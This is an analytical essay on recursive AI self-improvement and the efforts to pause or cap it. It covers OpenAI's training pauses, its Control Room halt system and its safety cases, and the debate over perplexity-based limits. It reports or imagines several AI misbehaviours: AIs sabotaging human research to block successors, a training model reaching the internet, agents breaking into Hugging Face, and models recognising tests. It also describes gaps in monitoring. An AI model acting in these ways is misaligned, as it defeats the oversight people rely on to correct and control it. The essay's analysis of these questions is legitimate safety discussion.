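Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that the self-improvement loop might stop on its own, because an AI deciding whether to build a more capable AI would have the same reasons to fear it that people usually do. A successor with different goals would compete with its creator and probably win. Salib uses words like "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act.

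An AI can't be sure of passing its goal on to a successor through training, because training doesn't reliably produce the goal it rewards. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Chests always outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI kept collecting keys it had no use for. Salib imagines an AI that people trained to make paper clips but that learned to value bending metal instead. It trains a successor with the same rewards, but the successor finds that casting paper clips works better, so the first AI has failed to pass on its goal.

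Salib therefore thinks the outcome depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities: recognising this risk, improving AI, and aligning a successor with itself. He expects them to come in that order, from easiest to hardest. AI would then refuse to improve AI beyond roughly human level, and people would have a fair chance of solving alignment first. If AI could align its successors early on, it would have no reason to stop. But Salib argues that alignment must then be easy, so people should be able to solve it too.

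So far the abilities have arrived in roughly this order. Salib noted in 2024 that GPT-4 could already explain the risk. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, and alignment remains unsolved. Yet Anthropic's progress has sped up rather than levelling off. Salib predicted a plateau only if the AI systems had a say, and companies still decide when to train a new model, so the speedup doesn't clearly refute him. He also warned that people might waste the opportunity by pushing ahead themselves. Still, the speedup means that nobody should count on reluctant AI systems to slow the loop while companies control it.

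A company might also avoid the problem by making AI cheaper to run instead of smarter. Exact copies have the same goals as the original, although Salib thinks they could still become rivals if each cared only about its own results. Under the growth equation, adding AI researchers alone could speed up progress considerably before any system had to build something much more intelligent than itself.

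Salib suggests that AI systems could cooperate more easily than people, because there might be very few of them and they could reveal their code to one another. They could then stop human researchers from building dangerous successors by corrupting data, adding bugs or damaging hardware. Such sabotage might prevent a superintelligence, but it might not reassure people, who would already have lost control of AI research. An AI worried about its successors could also try to make them share its goals, which is the deliberate corruption that Ord fears.

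### Whether superhuman AI arrives either way

Noah Smith doubts that any of this gives people much control. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, he argues that halving the pace of AI progress would only delay an explosion, for example from 2032 to 2037 or from 2028 to 2030. He thinks people could slow AI down if they were frightened enough, but only a complete halt could prevent an explosion, and he doesn't believe anyone could arrange one. Once an explosion began, he argues, AI would outpace human alignment researchers and determine its own alignment.

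Smith also thinks steady progress would lead to much the same result as an intelligence explosion. In three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that no human mathematician had solved, and nobody calls that an explosion. If progress continues at this rate, he expects AI to be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

The growth equation partly supports Smith's claim about delay. In the earlier case, where growth became infinite at month 32, halving the company's computing power would make every step take 1.87 times as long and move that point to month 60. This stretches the curve without changing its shape. A minimum time for each generation would change the shape, because growth could no longer become infinite. Requiring people to approve each new generation could impose such a minimum if their review took a fixed amount of time and the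 next generation could not start without it.

A delay would give people more time to correct mistakes. If each correction takes six months, a delay of five years allows ten more. Whether ten is enough depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows, but it is many more than the two that people would get if ten years of progress happened in one.

Smith argues that a complete halt is impossible, quoting the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that automation gives such a competitive advantage that forbidding it merely lets someone else get it first. Yet people have held back from some technologies, including human cloning and the most advanced biological weapons. These precedents are encouraging but weak, because those technologies would have been much less profitable than AI. Beliefs in the industry may matter too, as Heninger found when comparing AI with fusion. Vinge's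 prediction holds only if nearly everyone with the necessary chips continues to believe it. In November, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, urged the industry to rethink its assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

Smith's point about steady progress is harder to answer. If AI becomes superhuman without an intelligence explosion, people will still face misaligned systems, new weapons and struggles over power, but with somewhat more time between stages. The extra time makes control at the intermediate stages more useful, because each stage would last long enough for people to learn from it.

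However, holding AI at one of those stages would be harder than holding a reactor steady, because someone could steal the AI. Christiano thinks that if a company built a very powerful system and then delayed using it for safety reasons, there is a good chance that the system or the methods behind it would leak. The company would then be racing against a thief who had taken no precautions. He thinks companies should probably slow down now and use the time to improve their security, before they have a system that is too dangerous to let leak.

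## Attempts to slow or hold self-improvement part-way

When Christiano gave that advice in November 2026, OpenAI had already paused part of its training twice to improve its security. These pauses were the first practical test of whether people can stop at an intermediate stage. They showed that one company can halt some of its own work for days or weeks, but nobody has yet held all the leading companies at a chosen level of ability.

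### OpenAI's two pauses

The first pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had another reason to pause by 7 August, when it decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI defines this level as the ability to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

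OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* sets the company's rules for models with dangerous abilities. It requires strong safeguards while such a model is being developed, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI therefore decides for itself whether to pause, and it would lose money by pausing.

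OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). During the pause, its engineers strengthened the research systems and attacked them to find weaknesses. The largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while researchers used smaller runs to check how the models behaved. This was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pause delayed GPT-6 Astra but did not prevent its release in September, and OpenAI released a stronger version in November.

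The second pause began with a fault in the new defences. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September, a research model in training got limited internet access through a misconfigured part of the network and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this and an employee acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, and people were unsure whether it should have. Someone shut it down manually about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

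OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, and cut off their internet access when it resumed. It had also used AI agents to search for weaknesses in the services that still had some outside connection, and the agents found some in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

The pauses lasted 25 days in total. If all progress at OpenAI had stopped for that long, and time horizons otherwise doubled every 109 days, its models' time horizons would have been about 15% shorter. The real effect may have been smaller, because other research continued, or larger, because the biggest run stayed on hold for longer.

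### From noticing to stopping

In September, OpenAI noticed the problem but had no quick way to stop the run. In response, it announced Control Room, a central halt system, on 9 November. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each research job has its own ID, and the software that runs the model checks that ID with Control Room before generating more output. If a monitoring system flags a job to be stopped, it sends the ID to Control Room, which then refuses all further requests from that job. The model stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself breaks down, every job is blocked.

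This is far better than two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds start only once a person or an automated system triggers the stop. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. In the most serious cases, staff then had another 30 minutes to confirm it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the work if they couldn't. A job that needed a human decision could therefore run for about an hour before the 35 seconds started. Control Room also can't help with behaviour that the monitors miss, or with a copy of a model running on someone else's computers.

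OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The company says it won't charge customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI also argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, even if nobody has noticed a problem. Ideally they would produce a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Raj reports that every research job in which AI agents do the work must now have an approved safety case.

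A pause requires someone to find a fault first, whereas a safety case holds up the run until someone has argued that it is safe. The review could also set a minimum generation time. But OpenAI calls full safety cases a goal, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before. OpenAI also approves its own safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, adds testing and monitoring for the stage when staff start using a model inside the company and the model can start helping to build its successor.

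### Anthropic's call for a slower pace

Anthropic at first saw no need to follow OpenAI. It said in August that its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies had signed a letter about "pacing" the frontier, a milder term than stopping, and both were continuing development.

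On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. El Colombiano's *Anthropic revela cómo mide el riesgo* lists misalignment and recursive self-improvement as his two main reasons. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the call and said that outside evaluators should be able to examine companies' models.

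The essay was not binding, and the US government was not going to force anyone to follow it. ETV Bharat notes that President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. METR, which was studying Anthropic when the essay appeared, found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

Anthropic has since delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay sets Anthropic back, but only slightly at its present speed. Even if all its progress stopped for six weeks, a company moving at 1.9 times its old pace would still make about 1.7 times as much progress over the year as before.

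Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, asking for laws that require risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators inside AI companies. He wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and opposes a federal law that would broadly prevent states from setting stricter rules. But he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian countries might reach powerful AI first.

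Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of these proposals but thinks they fall well short. He complains that Amodei doesn't say whether he would want a pause if every relevant country joined it. An answer would separate Amodei's worry about rivals from his belief that Anthropic can build AI safely. Mowshowitz also doubts that required risk reports would reveal much about a company that wanted to hide something. For example, he says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law but uses a different one in practice.

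Amodei hopes that good practices will spread by example. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Setting an example has worked at least once, when OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company after Anthropic had done so. Example alone seems less likely to spread a long pause, because a rival gains more by continuing its work than by pausing too.

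### A ceiling on how far AI may exceed people

OpenAI's leaders had a direct interest in solving that problem. In a post on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) explains that they want common standards so that a developer can be careful without falling behind competitors.

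Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, because even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it. The limits would rise as safeguards and human abilities improved. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people can reliably monitor what a model does. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and thinks every leading company should promise the same.

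The plan built on a proposal that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made on 22 November. Pachocki expects that AI could help find fundamentally better training methods as soon as 2027, and that these could outpace work on monitoring. Under his proposal, developers would agree not to cross a limit until they reached some milestone, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that he did not say exactly what the milestone would be, how anyone would measure it or who would check.

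The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the *N* tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*)

Suppose a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the pre-training loss, which here is about 1.39.

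Perplexity is a useful yardstick partly because it is a single number that companies already track. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computing power does not. That matters because Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, and many with far fewer.

### Why a company could get round it

The figure for Anthropic's computing comes from Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, who replied to OpenAI on 4 December. Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity data and released Anthropic's own. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model after pre-training without changing its pre-training loss.

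IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. From GPT-4o to o3, the capability score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Epoch AI estimated that leading models gained 14 points a year, so this rise represents roughly a year and a half of progress. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

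Companies could also manipulate a model's perplexity by changing how they split text into tokens. Suppose the model's total loss on a passage is 400. If the passage is split into 250 tokens, the loss is 1.6 per token and the perplexity is about 5. If it is split into 200 longer tokens, the loss is 2 per token and the perplexity is over 7. The model then seems weaker, although its predictions are just as good. Measuring the loss per character would prevent this. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that differences in training data also make companies hard to compare.

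Kaplan's most important objection is that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's recent tests, models with more pre-training had lower misalignment scores, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He warned that this trend is hard to interpret because models are also getting better at recognising tests. He also accepted that models with stronger pre-training can do more of their reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. A limit on pre-training might therefore make AI easier to monitor but more likely to misbehave.

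Altman and Brockman want to combine perplexity with other evaluations, so Kaplan's figures rule out a limit on perplexity alone, but not a set of limits that includes it. Mowshowitz also observes that OpenAI's pre-training barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has improved a great deal since, so perplexity may be more informative now than it was for the models in the table.

Any limit gives companies a reason to make progress in ways the limit doesn't measure. Kaplan would rather use several measures, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up research. Companies would find it harder to get around all of them than just one, especially with independent auditors working on site.

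He also suggests that companies wait before using a new frontier model internally to develop its successor. This seems the most promising of his ideas for slowing recursive self-improvement, because it directly limits how often a new model can help build the next. With a two-month wait, for example, this could happen at most six times a year, however fast the AI researchers worked. An auditor could check dates more easily than a model's level of intelligence, though a company might still try to avoid the wait by calling a new model an update.

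### What governments could require

All of these measures depend on companies agreeing to them. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare rules in advance, because an intelligence explosion could outpace lawmakers. Companies would report how much of their research is done by AI, how they oversee it and what goes wrong. Independent evaluators might have to test models before staff use them, or work permanently inside the companies. Chan and colleagues compare this to American nuclear regulation and bank supervision. Mowshowitz says evaluators already inside AI companies have less access than employees do, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

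Chan and colleagues also suggest limiting how much AI's capabilities may increase within a given period. Suppose a company's best model could gain at most 8 points on Epoch's index in any six months. The limit would barely affect a company gaining 16 points a year, but one gaining 32 would use up its allowance in three months and have to wait another three. The rule would prevent an explosion without holding AI at any particular level. To work, it would have to cover unreleased models, because those models do the research.

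In an emergency, governments could arrange for data centre operators to pause particular AI research jobs. This would be similar to Control Room, except that people outside the company would make the decision. International agreements would also need ways to check that nobody was secretly continuing the research.

Some members of the US Congress want to go much further. Reason magazine reported in November that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. Casar has called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

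A narrower ban would still have to define what it forbids. AI already writes most of the code at the companies that build it, so banning all AI help with AI research would outlaw normal work. If the law banned only fully automated research, a company could comply by keeping one person to approve everything. A workable ban would probably have to limit the pace of self-improvement or require a review between generations, which again raises the problem of measurement.

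### The case against stopping

A halt could delay great benefits. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion might bring medical cures and new technologies forward by years or even decades, and a delay would harm people who needed those cures. The harm grows with the length of the halt, so it is a serious objection to an indefinite ban but only a weak one to an 11-day pause.

Rivals are a more immediate problem. Between July and October, OpenAI paused twice while Anthropic finished training three successive models. Chan and colleagues also cite an estimate that openly released models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If the leading companies stopped and everyone else continued at the same speed, the others would catch up in about four months, and the world would be no safer unless the leaders had used that time well. Catching up might take longer, since the followers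 learn a good deal from the leaders. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead over China allows for more caution than Amodei believes it does. Amodei says there are other ways to slow China down, and he supports three bills for that purpose.

OpenAI paused twice without any promise from its rivals, so competition doesn't make every pause impossible. But both pauses were short, and the company could expect to resume with better security. An indefinite halt would require the company to give up much more.

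The power to halt AI research could be dangerous. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use a badly designed rule to slow every company except one that it favoured. If self-improvement works as its believers expect, even a few months of this could give the favoured company, and whoever controlled it, a lasting advantage. Clear public criteria that applied to every developer would make this abuse easier to spot, but companies would also know exactly which measurements to get round.
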